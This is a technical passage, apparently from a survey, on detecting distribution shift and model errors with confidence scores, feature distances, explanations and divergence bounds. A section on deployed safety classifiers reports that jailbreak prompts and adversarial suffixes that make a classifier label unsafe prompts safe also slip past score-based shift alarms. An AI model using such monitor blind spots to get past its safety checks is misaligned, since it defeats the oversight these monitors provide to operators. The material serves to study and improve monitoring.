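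Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap with a different internal signal, the way a network's features change when some of its attention heads are switched off. Across 19 settings and seven datasets, a linear classifier trained on labeled OOD examples detected them with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector trained without those labels matched it. For newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the linear classifier reached 0.88, while the other detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60. The network therefore often represents the difference, but a monitor without labeled OOD examples has no way to locate it.

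Confidence is also a flawed way to define shift, because a model can be unsure about normal inputs and confident about OOD ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so the classifier spreads its probability among them. When Li and colleagues compared these ambiguous photographs with ImageNet-OOD, confidence-based scores separated the two with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of their classes, as about normal images.

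These failures are common. Across 14 models and three OOD collections, a softmax threshold that accepted 95% of normal images also accepted 66.5% of OOD images on average. The energy score accepted over 60%, so it lost most of the advantage it had shown on CIFAR-10. The largest model did better, but its softmax score still accepted 56% of ImageNet-OOD. Adding the softmax and Mahalanobis scores helped with textures but gave no clear advantage on the other two collections.

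### Why the usual repairs fall short

Epistemic uncertainty shrinks as normal data accumulate. Each new example rules out some parameter settings, and the remaining settings agree more and more, even about inputs unlike anything in the training set. This weakens the apparent case for using epistemic uncertainty as a fix, which is that it should be high wherever the model has seen little data.

A one-parameter model shows how this happens. Suppose $y = \theta x$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and the model learns $\theta$ from $n$ examples whose inputs have an average square of 1. With no strong prior belief about $\theta$, the variance in the model's prediction at $x$ due to uncertainty about $\theta$ is

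$$\frac{\sigma^2 x^2}{n}.$$

At $x = 10$, far from most of the training data, this variance is $\sigma^2$ after 100 examples and $\sigma^2/100$ after 10,000, even if none of the additional examples is near 10.

Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty disappears with unlimited normal data, so if it were the right measure, there would no longer be any out-of-distribution inputs. They also tested a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks that had a distribution over the parameters of its final layer. As the training set grew, detection got worse and approached the performance of a single network with no epistemic uncertainty.

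The argument works best against a monitor that has a fixed threshold or uses total uncertainty, where the aleatoric part eventually becomes much larger than the epistemic part. In the one-parameter model, the epistemic variance at $x = 10$ is 100 times the variance at $x = 1$, however large $n$ becomes. A monitor that isolated the epistemic part and kept adjusting its threshold could therefore still rank the two inputs correctly. It is less clear whether this would work in a large network, because epistemic uncertainty has to be approximated in practice.

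Another repair, outlier exposure, trains the network to be unsure about examples of OOD data. It adds a second term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{normal}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\ell(f(x'), u)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, $\alpha$ sets the weight of the outliers, and $u$ gives every class the same probability. Training therefore penalizes the network for preferring any class when its input is an outlier. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier this way, using a varied set of other photographs as outliers. The classifier got better at detecting most kinds of new class, but not handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers.

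Training the network to be unsure about a large and varied set of inputs lowered its accuracy by more than 10 points under covariate shift, both on noisy or blurred images and on pictures of the same classes from other collections. An unusual picture of a truck may resemble those inputs more than it resembles the training trucks, and the network then loses the evidence it needs to label the picture correctly. For a system that should keep working when conditions change a little, this loss of accuracy outweighs the benefit.

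A more direct approach is to add an "anything else" class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It assigned bottles and cans to the extra class but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. The method works if developers can anticipate what kinds of inputs the model will receive, but they often can't.

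### When low confidence is the better signal

Li and colleagues claim in their paper's title that OOD detection methods "answer the wrong questions", which assumes that the right question is where an input came from. A developer may care more about whether the model's answer is wrong. Low confidence is directly relevant to that, and catching errors was one of the two original purposes of the softmax score.

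Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, make nearly the opposite complaint. The stated goal of most papers on OOD detection is to catch a classifier's failures, but they test whether a method can predict an "outlier" label that doesn't depend on the classifier. This test rewards a monitor for accepting a familiar image that the classifier gets wrong. Jaeger and colleagues instead measured how often the classifier was wrong on the inputs that each score let through. Their tests covered several image tasks and included corrupted images, unfamiliar subclasses and entirely new classes. Plain softmax confidence performed best overall, ahead of methods designed for OOD detection.

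*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) also found that methods that were better at detecting OOD inputs did not necessarily catch more errors on familiar kinds of image. Softmax confidence was among the scores that detected errors much better than chance. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews the later literature and concludes that softmax confidence remains a strong baseline for catching errors, while feature-based scores such as Mahalanobis distance are aimed more at detecting OOD inputs. It also cites a benchmark on medical images under distribution shift in which no single score was always best.

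Some of the failures that Li and colleagues report look less serious from this point of view. For example, if a photograph shows a desk, a keyboard and a mouse, low confidence is a reasonable warning that the classifier may not name the object the user had in mind. Li and colleagues also tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Confidence-based scores accepted about 95% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset built from image captions. This was the same rate as for normal data, so the scores did not detect the shift. But SNLI poses the same task with the same three answers, so there is no error to detect when the model still answers correctly.

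New classes are different, because a classifier that can only answer "airplane", "cat" or "truck" is wrong about every dog. A monitor should therefore flag dogs whether it is meant to catch errors or OOD inputs. The three image collections were chosen for classes outside ImageNet's thousand, so nearly every image that the softmax monitor accepted was also an error that it missed. The "wrong question" criticism is therefore strong for semantic shift but weak for covariate shift. Li and colleagues themselves note that designers try to keep a network's predictions the same under harmless changes, which makes those predictions a poor way to detect such changes.

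Confident errors also occur on familiar tasks. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, studied safety classifiers, which label a language model's prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. They trained small probes to estimate whether each verdict agreed with the policy of the organization using the classifier. Probes that used the classifier's internal state caught 9 to 49 percentage points more of the unsafe items it had passed than probes that used only its confidence score. The classifier had labeled most of the missed items "safe" with high confidence. Its internal state contained the information needed to catch them, but extracting that information required examples labeled according to the policy, which a purely model-relative monitor does not have.

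### Shifts in predictions and explanations

A monitor that looks at many inputs together can compare distributions of the model's outputs, much as the tests in the previous section compared distributions of inputs. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, define three ways in which a new dataset $D_{\text{new}}$ can differ from the training data $D_{\text{tr}}$:

- **OOD data:** the inputs in $D_{\text{new}}$ and $D_{\text{tr}}$ come from different distributions.
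- **OOD predictions:** the model's predictions $f(D_{\text{new}})$ and $f(D_{\text{tr}})$ come from different distributions.
- **OOD explanations:** the explanations $S(f, D_{\text{new}})$ and $S(f, D_{\text{tr}})$ come from different distributions.

The explanation $S(f,x)$ is a list of Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input's features. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the prediction when that feature becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. For a linear model with independent features, it is $a_j(x_j - \mu_j)$, where $a_j$ is the feature's coefficient and $\mu_j$ its average.

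Shapley values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, so if the distribution of predictions changes, the distribution of explanations must change too. But the explanations can also change when the distribution of predictions stays the same. Suppose the model computes $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$, with $x_1$ spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the training data and $x_2$ between 1 and 2. If the two ranges swap in deployment, the distribution of predictions doesn't change. But the contribution of $x_1$, relative to its training average, moves from between −0.5 and 0.5 to between 0.5 and 1.5, and the contribution of $x_2$ falls by the same amount. A monitor of explanations can detect this change, which a monitor of predictions would miss.

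Mougan and colleagues test for a shift by training a second classifier to distinguish explanations of new data from explanations of held-out normal data. The classifier's AUROC measures the size of the shift. Their simulations show two advantages over testing each input feature separately. In one, two features kept their individual distributions but became slightly correlated. Tests on the features found no shift (p = 0.33 and 0.60), but tests on their Shapley values did (p < $10^{-147}$). In the other, only a feature irrelevant to the prediction changed. The input test detected a shift, but the explanations and predictions stayed the same, so a monitor based on them would not have raised a needless alarm.

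They also tried the method on US census data, with a model trained on 2014 data from California to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes. Among the 2018 datasets, the model's explanations differed least from the 2014 ones in California and most in Puerto Rico. Citizenship status contributed most to the difference in Puerto Rico, so a developer could investigate that feature first.

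In the linear case, an explanation monitor is close to a data-relative monitor that ignores unused features and gives more weight to important ones. Like that monitor, it cannot detect a concept shift. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) gives an example in which two features swap their effects on the correct answer while their distributions stay the same. Detecting the change requires training a second model on newly labeled data and comparing its explanations with the first model's. For the same reason, Mougan and colleagues do not claim that their detector can predict a loss of accuracy.

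### Alarms on the scores of safety classifiers

The simplest population monitor for a safety classifier tracks its output, the probability that a prompt is unsafe. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested such monitors on four classifiers: two small encoder models, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two larger language models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each test stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 prompts of one of five new kinds: paraphrased harmful prompts, prompts in Singlish, harmful passages embedded in long texts, jailbreaks from public collections, or harmful prompts with machine-optimized suffixes. Testing each classifier on each kind with 20 random seeds and two window sizes gave 800 runs.

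The alarm measures the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap between the most recent 100 or 200 scores and the same number from the start of the stream. Leong set each threshold by running the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts and taking the 97th percentile of the largest gaps. A run counted as a detection only if the alarm went off after the shift began and did not go off on a matching stream without a shift.

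By this standard, the monitor succeeded in 694 of the 800 runs, or 86.8%. Without the requirement for a quiet matching stream, the success rate was 91.5%. Every shifted stream eventually set off an alarm, so all the failures were alarms at the wrong time or on the wrong stream. With the smaller window, the monitor took an average of about 40 prompts after the shift to detect it. The slowest combination was Llama Guard on Singlish, at 94 prompts, and the fastest was DeBERTa on public jailbreaks, at 24. The classifiers ranked differently depending on the kind of shift. For example, paraphrases took longer to detect with the two large models than with the small ones, while suffixes took longest with DeBERTa.

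The share of unshifted streams with false alarms ranged from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa. Each stream was 500 prompts long, so even if these rates held in longer use, a deployed monitor would raise a false alarm at least once every 5,000 to 25,000 prompts, depending on the model. The measured rates may also be too low, because the streams used to set the thresholds overlapped with those used to measure false alarms.

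DeBERTa's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture that included general conversation, code and creative writing. Resetting the threshold on the mixed traffic brought the rate down to 2.6%, so the reference distribution matters as much here as it does for a data-relative monitor. Gradual changes are also hard to detect. In a simulation with DeBERTa, the alarm reached 80% detection only when the new prompts made up at least a fifth of the traffic.

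Leong says the benchmark measures a constructed change in scores, not "accuracy degradation". The reference prompts were harmless and most of the new ones were harmful, so even a classifier that labeled every prompt correctly would have set off the alarm. In the tests with long texts, the software kept only the first 1,000 characters of each prompt, which removed the harmful passage from two-thirds of them. The alarm still went off within 25 to 47 prompts on average, largely in response to harmless text.

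The alarm can also miss a classifier's failures, because an error that makes an unsafe prompt look safe also makes its score look normal. In an additional test, Leong used 22 prompts whose suffixes had caused DeBERTa to label them safe. DeBERTa's scores for these prompts looked like those for ordinary harmless prompts, and the alarm based on its scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. Llama Guard gave most of the same prompts high scores, and its alarm went off in 14 of 40 runs. The test is too small to estimate a detection rate.

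One response is to monitor estimated errors instead of raw scores. Sandoval and Topcu did this with their probes, on streams in which a new category of harmful content gradually grew from nothing to 30% of the traffic. Their alarm and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov alarm on the classifier's scores both detected all 100 simulated campaigns. The alarm on estimated errors typically went off earlier, when the new category made up 11.5% of the traffic, compared with 13.4% for the score alarm. But it also raised false alarms on 14 of 90 clean streams, while the score alarm raised none, so it is hard to tell how much of the earlier detection came from a better signal and how much from a more sensitive threshold.

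## Defining shift by whether the model is still correct

An alarm on estimated errors is meant to detect wrong verdicts rather than unusual scores, and OOD can be defined in the same way. Under this definition, an input is OOD if the model gets it wrong and in-distribution if the model gets it right, regardless of how unusual the input looks.

### The scope of a model

Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a model $f$ as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

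$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = y(x)\}$$

Here $y(x)$ is the correct answer for $x$. Out-of-model-scope detection is the goal of finding inputs outside this set, rather than a particular method. The same softmax or Mahalanobis score can be used for this goal or for OOD detection.

This definition depends on the model rather than the reference data, so replacing the model can change which inputs count as shifted even if the data stay the same. *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) compared two image classifiers of similar design, an ordinary ImageNet network and a version of CLIP trained on a much more diverse collection of images. On a newer set of photographs gathered in much the same way as ImageNet, the ordinary network was right 72.4% of the time and CLIP 59.5%. On ImageNet-R, which shows familiar objects in other artistic styles, the ordinary network was right 36.2% of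 the time and CLIP 60.6%. A monitor that used only the images would treat them identically whichever classifier was running, but a perfect correctness monitor would have to reject different images for each.

Language models differ in the same way. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models the same closed questions. Every model was correct on 31% of them, and on another 67% some were correct and others wrong, so a law firm that switched models would also change which questions it could trust the model to answer. Switching does not always help, though. In an earlier round of *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, every model failed the same 62% of the counting questions.

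### What a perfect OOD detector misses

Like Jaeger and colleagues, Guérin and colleagues argue that OOD detection is only a proxy for catching errors. Their experiments used small image networks that are now mainly of historical interest, but the argument does not depend on how good the networks were.

Guérin and colleagues first made the CIFAR-10 test images brighter. The network classified 93.7% of the original images correctly, and its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as they raised the brightness factor to 2, 3 and 4. These results don't show at what brightness the images become out-of-distribution (OOD). A monitor that rejected every image at factor 2 would discard about four correct answers for each error it caught, while one that accepted every image at factor 4 would let through errors on 62% of them. Developers could choose a minimum accuracy and call any set of images below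 it OOD, but that rule can't determine whether a single image is OOD. They could instead call an image OOD if the network misclassifies it, provided that the image still has a correct answer. Some of the brightest images are so washed out that Guérin and colleagues ask whether one of them is still a dog.

They then built 54 scenarios from three image collections, nine shifts for each collection, and two networks. A third of the shifts introduced new classes, a third changed the brightness, blur or resolution, and a third were adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to make the network fail. Since the researchers knew which images they had shifted, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector. In most of the new-class scenarios, this detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, and all the missed errors were on familiar images. It did worse under the other shifts, where it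 also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

The 7% depends heavily on how many of the test images belong to new classes. If new classes make up a share $\pi$ of the inputs and the model's accuracy on familiar inputs is $a$, a perfect OOD detector catches this share of all errors:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)(1-a)}$$

In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) reused the same networks. They reported 93% accuracy for one network on CIFAR-10 and 73% for one on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Putting these accuracies into the formula gives the following results.

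| Share of inputs from new classes | Errors caught, 93% accurate model | Errors caught, 73% accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 79% |
| 10% | 61% | 29% |
| 1% | 13% | 4% |

If new classes are rare in deployment, most errors happen on familiar inputs, and even a flawless OOD detector misses nearly all of them.

The choice of goal also changed the rankings when Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors across the 54 scenarios. One of them, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the features of the training images and rejects anything outside them. It clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it had no such advantage at detecting OOD images.

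This definition also affects which data the monitor should learn from. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. These images belong to the training distribution but not to the model's scope, and their features are often outliers that enlarge the monitor's boxes. Leaving out misclassified training images raised a simple box monitor's average recall from 75% to 77%, while its precision stayed at about 68%. This small gain takes almost no extra work.

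### Which inputs to accept

Researchers have long disagreed about whether a monitor should reject every shifted input or only inputs from new classes, leaving the model to cope with covariate shift. Averly and Chao decide this for each input by whether the model classifies it correctly. They label the input $+1$ (accept) if $f(x) = y$ and $-1$ (reject) if $f(x) \neq y$.

| Input | Reject all shifted inputs | Reject only new classes | Reject the model's errors |
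|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, answered correctly | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Familiar, answered wrongly | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Covariate shift, answered correctly | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Covariate shift, answered wrongly | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| New class | Reject | Reject | Reject |

The two older policies are special cases of the new one. If a classifier never errs on familiar inputs, rejecting all shifted inputs would be right if the classifier always erred under covariate shift, and rejecting only new classes would be right if it never did. Real classifiers are in between, erring on some covariate-shifted inputs but not all.

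Averly and Chao tested five scores on several ImageNet classifiers. Plain softmax confidence was the best at catching errors, as in the tests by Jaeger and colleagues. This was true of every classifier on familiar images, and generally true under covariate shift. No score was consistently best on new classes, where softmax confidence did worse than newer scores on the most accurate classifiers but better than them on the CLIP network.

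Part of softmax confidence's apparent weakness on new classes came from how researchers set the threshold. They usually set it to accept 95% of familiar images, including those the classifier gets wrong. Averly and Chao instead set it to accept 95% of the familiar images the classifier gets right. These tend to have higher confidence, which raises the threshold. With the stricter threshold, all five scores let through fewer images from new classes, and softmax confidence improved the most, to roughly the level of the others. The stricter threshold also rejects more familiar images, but most of those are images the classifier gets wrong.

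More accurate classifiers usually made errors that were easier to detect. But one network, trained with a newer recipe, was more accurate than many of the others and made errors that were harder to detect. Developers who upgrade a model therefore need to test its monitor again, even if the new model is more accurate.

In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) repeated the comparison using 19 existing scores and newer networks. The table gives the AUROC for separating errors from correct answers, averaged over 77 sets of corrupted, unusually difficult or artistic images.

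| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Energy | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| CANARY (Shin and Kim's score) | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

On the first network, the Mahalanobis score was worse than chance, so errors tended to score as more normal than correct answers. All the images belonged to classes the networks were trained on, so the comparison does not test the detection of new classes, which is what Mahalanobis distance and energy were mainly designed for.

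Shin and Kim explain the pattern by what each score adds to softmax confidence. A distance between classes in feature space mostly measures how well the input separates from other classes, which the confidence already reflects. CANARY therefore removes the 512 directions in which the features vary most. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance to the hundredth-nearest correctly classified training image of the predicted class, then combines this distance with the confidence. By AUROC, the combined score matched or beat softmax confidence in 379 of 385 tests, but most gains were small. CANARY cannot detect a shifted image that looks entirely typical of the wrong class.

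### No answer key at run time

Dario and colleagues call the scope "purely theoretical" because it requires knowing the right answer to every input. The perfect correctness monitor in the invented example has the same requirement.

Guérin and colleagues reply that correctness is a way to evaluate monitors, which developers can do on labeled data before deployment. The monitor itself can use confidence, features or anything else available at run time. This answers the objection for comparing monitors, but it helps less with deployment, because the labeled examples may not resemble the inputs that later cause trouble.

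Setting a threshold that separates a model's errors from its correct answers is difficult. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, set one monitor's threshold to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images. The monitor missed 4% of the images in one collection of new classes and 51% in another, although a CIFAR-10 classifier is wrong about all of them. Dang and colleagues tuned the threshold on labeled errors, choosing the value that maximized the F1 score, a common average of precision and recall. In 116 of 864 experiments, the resulting monitor rejected every image in the evaluation set. They blame the imbalance between errors and correct answers in the tuning data. They also point out that developers would normally train the model on examples of any threats they expected, so a monitor is most needed for threats that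 nobody had examples of when setting the threshold.

Asking the model where it will fail is a poor substitute for labels. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) asked models to predict how many of 100 visual questions of a given kind they would answer correctly. Their predictions identified the harder of two kinds of question in 52% to 68% of pairs, depending on which examples the researchers showed them, while guessing would give 50%. The average scores of other models identified it in 94% of pairs, but calculating those scores required labels. A later section covers ways to estimate the error rate in deployment from only a few labels.

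### Hard inputs and new inputs

The label "reject" covers both a blurry photograph of a cat and a clear photograph of an animal the classifier has never seen. A sharper picture might fix the first problem, but the second requires a new class. A monitor that reports only a probable error doesn't show developers which fix is needed.

Dario and colleagues therefore keep separate monitors for separate causes in their landing system. Besides the data-relative and model-relative monitors, a third uses the aircraft's position and attitude to check whether the approach is within permitted limits, such as a descent no steeper than 3.8 degrees. They restrict the data-relative monitor to the input data because an alarm from a monitor that reads the model's internal features could mean either that the image is unusual or that the model has misread an ordinary one.

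This is a good reason to keep data-relative monitors, but not to rely on them to decide whether to use an answer. A system can reject an input because the model is probably wrong, then use the data-relative score to help find out why. When Averly and Chao evaluate monitors, they similarly report results separately for errors on familiar inputs, errors under covariate shift and new classes. A single average could hide that a score detects new classes well but ordinary errors badly.

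The diagnosis may be least reliable when conditions change. *TrustLoRA* (2025), which also aims to reject both kinds of failure, finds that models have difficulty distinguishing known classes from new ones after the known classes undergo covariate shift. Averly and Chao found that separating correct answers on familiar images from errors on shifted ones was usually easy, but accepting correct answers on shifted images while rejecting errors on familiar ones was much harder. Softmax confidence performed best on the harder task.

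### Right answers by luck

A model can be right by chance, and the definition then counts the input as in scope. One of the hardest questions in the Colombian law benchmark depends on a 2024 court ruling issued too late to be in the models' training data. One of the 15 models answered it correctly, possibly by guessing. Some covariate shifts raise the same problem with images. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that certain artefacts make an image unsuitable for the task, so the system should discard the model's prediction as unreliable. It also acknowledges that no universal boundary separates those shifts from the ones a model should handle.

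Luck matters more for language models, because they can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured how consistent 18 current models are on 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and 100% when one success in four was enough. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. Across all the models, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

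These rates do not estimate how often the models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries. But the results show that an ordinary, easy question can be in a strong model's scope on one attempt and outside it on the next. A data-relative monitor has little reason to flag an input as ordinary as a picture of coffee mugs.

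Small changes in how a tester asks a question have a similar effect. *Measured or Real?* (2026) gave models 2,365 easy science questions under 32 prompt formats, which varied the wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. It then estimated how repeatable each question's difficulty was, on a scale where 1 means perfectly repeatable. With one format, the figure was at most 0.65 for every model. Averaging over all 32 raised it to at least 0.85 for every model that did better than chance. An estimate of a model's scope from a single run is therefore partly noise.

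One remedy is to require reliability instead of a single correct answer:

$$D_f^{\delta} = \{x : \Pr[f(x') = y(x')] \geq 1 - \delta\}$$

Here $x'$ is a harmless variant of $x$, and the probability covers both the choice of variant and the randomness in the model's answer. This condition excludes most lucky guesses, but it takes many more tests to check. To show with 95% confidence that a model answers one question correctly at least 95% of the time, a tester would need 59 correct answers in a row.

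Valentin, whose aim is to certify models for uses such as aviation, varies the model instead of the question. Suppose developers train it many times, with different random seeds, samples of the training data or architectures. An input is in-distribution if it meets three conditions:

- A correct answer exists. The angle of approach to a runway has none if the picture shows a cat.
- The models' estimates of their own uncertainty are very likely to hold for this input.
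- The models give similar predictions.

Whether an input is OOD then depends on the whole training setup, including the data, the architecture and the optimizer. If only one exact set of parameters gets an input right, the input is still OOD. The definition also allows some error, as long as it is within the range that the model gave. Suppose a model estimates that an aircraft is 3 meters from the runway's center line, give or take 1 meter, and the true distance is 3.8 meters. The error is less than 1 meter, so this input can count as in-distribution.

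The second condition is hard to check because one can't tell from a single input whether uncertainty estimates hold. Valentin proposes testing them on groups of similar inputs, such as images taken at dusk. In simulations, a test with a 10% error margin needed about 10,000 examples per group to fail a perfectly calibrated model less than 1% of the time. The third condition is weak because similar models can agree and all be wrong. For example, linear models fitted to the same data will make nearly the same predictions far beyond it, even if the true relationship is no longer linear there. Valentin calls this false generalization. Varying the architecture as well as the random seed makes agreement stronger evidence, but does not remove the problem.

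### When there is no single right answer

The equation $f(x) = y$ assumes that each input has one correct answer that everyone can recognize. Even runway detection doesn't quite fit this assumption, because the box a model draws around a runway will never match the true box exactly. Dario and colleagues count a detection as correct if the area where the two boxes overlap is at least 70% of the area they cover together. Many applications use 50%. If the model's box is the right size but a fifth of its width too far to one side, the figure is 67%, so the detection is in scope at the 50% threshold and out of scope at the 70% threshold.

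A more general definition replaces equality with a tolerance:

$$D_{f,\epsilon} = \{x : L(x, f(x)) \leq \epsilon\}$$

The loss $L$ measures how unacceptable the output is, and $\epsilon$ is the highest loss the developers will tolerate. For a model that writes essays, gives advice or carries out tasks on a computer, the scope is not defined until someone writes $L$. Kelly and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by leaving out image generation and concentrating on text answers they could grade objectively.

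For open-ended outputs, the specification might be a written policy, a set of graded examples or a second model that scores the responses. Each can be wrong or incomplete, and reasonable people may want different ones. One company may want its model to explain how to pick a lock when a user asks, while another may want it to refuse. The same response to the same prompt is then in scope for one and out of scope for the other. The boundary can also move when a company revises its policy, even if the model and its users' requests stay the same.

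## Detecting harmful shift when few labels arrive

A loss function defines what counts as an error, but developers still need to know how often errors happen in deployment. They usually have correct answers, or labels, for the reference data but few or none for the deployment data. A harmful-shift alarm has to detect from this limited evidence whether the model's risk, meaning its average loss, has risen by more than a set tolerance.

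### What unlabeled inputs leave open

A hypothetical spam filter, $f(x) = x$, marks a message as spam if it contains a link ($x = 1$) and as legitimate if it doesn't ($x = 0$). The true label is $y = 1$ for spam and $y = 0$ for legitimate mail. In the reference data, half of all messages are spam, and links appear in 90% of the spam and 30% of the legitimate mail. So 60% of all messages contain a link, and the filter misclassifies 20% of all messages.

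In deployment, the share of messages with links rises to 78%. This could be a covariate shift, in which everybody sends more links but a message with a link is still spam 75% of the time and a message without one 12.5% of the time. It could also be a label shift, in which spammers have become more active and 80% of messages are now spam, but spam and legitimate mail each look the same as before.

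| | Reference | Deployment, $P(y \mid x)$ fixed | Deployment, $P(x \mid y)$ fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a link | 60% | 78% | 78% |
| Messages that are spam | 50% | 61.25% | 80% |
| Legitimate mail marked as spam | 15% | 19.5% | 6% |
| Spam let through | 5% | 2.75% | 8% |
| Total error | 20% | 22.25% | 14% |

The unlabeled messages look exactly the same in both cases, even though the filter got worse in the first and better in the second. Collecting more of them doesn't help, because they can only be used to measure the 78%. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, an alarm would be right in the first case and wrong in the second. Labeling about 230 randomly chosen messages would distinguish the two cases with a 5% chance of a mistake either way.

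Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that this problem is general. Even if developers know exactly the reference distribution, including its labels, and the distribution of deployment inputs, they can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on deployment data only if their assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible $Q(y \mid x)$. If two remain possible, some classifier is more accurate under one than under the other. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard, in general, as finding the best possible classifier for the deployment data.

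Either assumption in the spam example would be enough to estimate the error. Under covariate shift, developers can reweight the reference errors by $Q(x)/P(x)$, which is 1.3 for messages with links and 0.55 for the rest. Under label shift, they can reweight by $Q(y)/P(y)$, which is 1.6 for spam and 0.4 for legitimate mail. Each calculation is correct only when its own assumption holds. If neither holds, the true error could be anything from 0% to 100%.

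Methods that estimate accuracy from unlabeled data therefore always rely on an assumption, even if it is unstated. For example, a developer might perfectly calibrate the spam filter's confidence scores on the reference data and then average the scores in deployment. The estimated error would be 22.25% in both cases, so averaging confidence amounts to assuming covariate shift.

Garg and colleagues propose a different estimator, average thresholded confidence. If a classifier errs on 10% of the labeled reference examples, they find the confidence level that 10% of those examples fall below. The estimated error in deployment is the share of inputs that fall below the same level. In tests on image and text datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. Their theorem implies that the method must fail on some shifts, and its output doesn't indicate when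 it has failed.

### Counting only the shifts that a class of models can register

Some of the differences between two distributions cannot affect any model of the kind in use. If every available spam filter looks only at links, a change in the color of the text is irrelevant. The $\mathcal{H}$-divergence makes this idea precise. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be a class of classifiers with two possible outputs, such as all linear ones. Then

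$$d_{\mathcal{H}}(P,Q) = \max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \big| P(h(x)=1) - Q(h(x)=1) \big|.$$

It measures how well the best classifier in the class can tell reference inputs from deployment inputs. In the spam example it is 0.18, the rise in the share of messages with links.

This number doesn't yet say anything about errors. To connect the two, Shai Ben-David and colleagues introduced a refinement in 2010, the $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$-divergence, which looks at where pairs of classifiers disagree. Write $\epsilon_P(h,h')$ for the share of reference inputs on which $h$ and $h'$ give different answers, and $\epsilon_Q(h,h')$ for the same share in deployment. The divergence is the largest change in this share over all pairs:

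$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P,Q) = \max_{h,h' \in \mathcal{H}} \big| \epsilon_Q(h,h') - \epsilon_P(h,h') \big|$$

(Some authors define it as twice this and halve it later.) If $R_P(f)$ and $R_Q(f)$ are the model's error rates on the two distributions, then

$$R_Q(f) \leq R_P(f) + d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P,Q) + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \big[ R_P(h) + R_Q(h) \big].$$

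The proof takes three steps. Let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves the minimum in $\lambda$. Wherever $f$ is wrong in deployment, either $f$ disagrees with $h^*$ or $h^*$ is wrong too, so $R_Q(f)$ is at most $\epsilon_Q(f,h^*) + R_Q(h^*)$. The disagreement rates on $Q$ and $P$ differ by at most the divergence. On the reference data, $f$ and $h^*$ can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens on a fraction of at most $R_P(f) + R_P(h^*)$ of the inputs.

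Developers can measure the first term on labeled reference data and the second on unlabeled data. Measuring the third term, $\lambda$, requires deployment labels, so they have to assume that it is small, meaning that some single classifier in the class does well on both distributions. This assumption rules out any large concept shift.

The bound is very loose for the spam filter. The divergence is 0.18, and $\lambda$ is 0.4225 under the covariate shift and 0.34 under the label shift. The bound on the error is therefore about 80% in the first case and 72% in the second, while the true errors are 22.25% and 14%.

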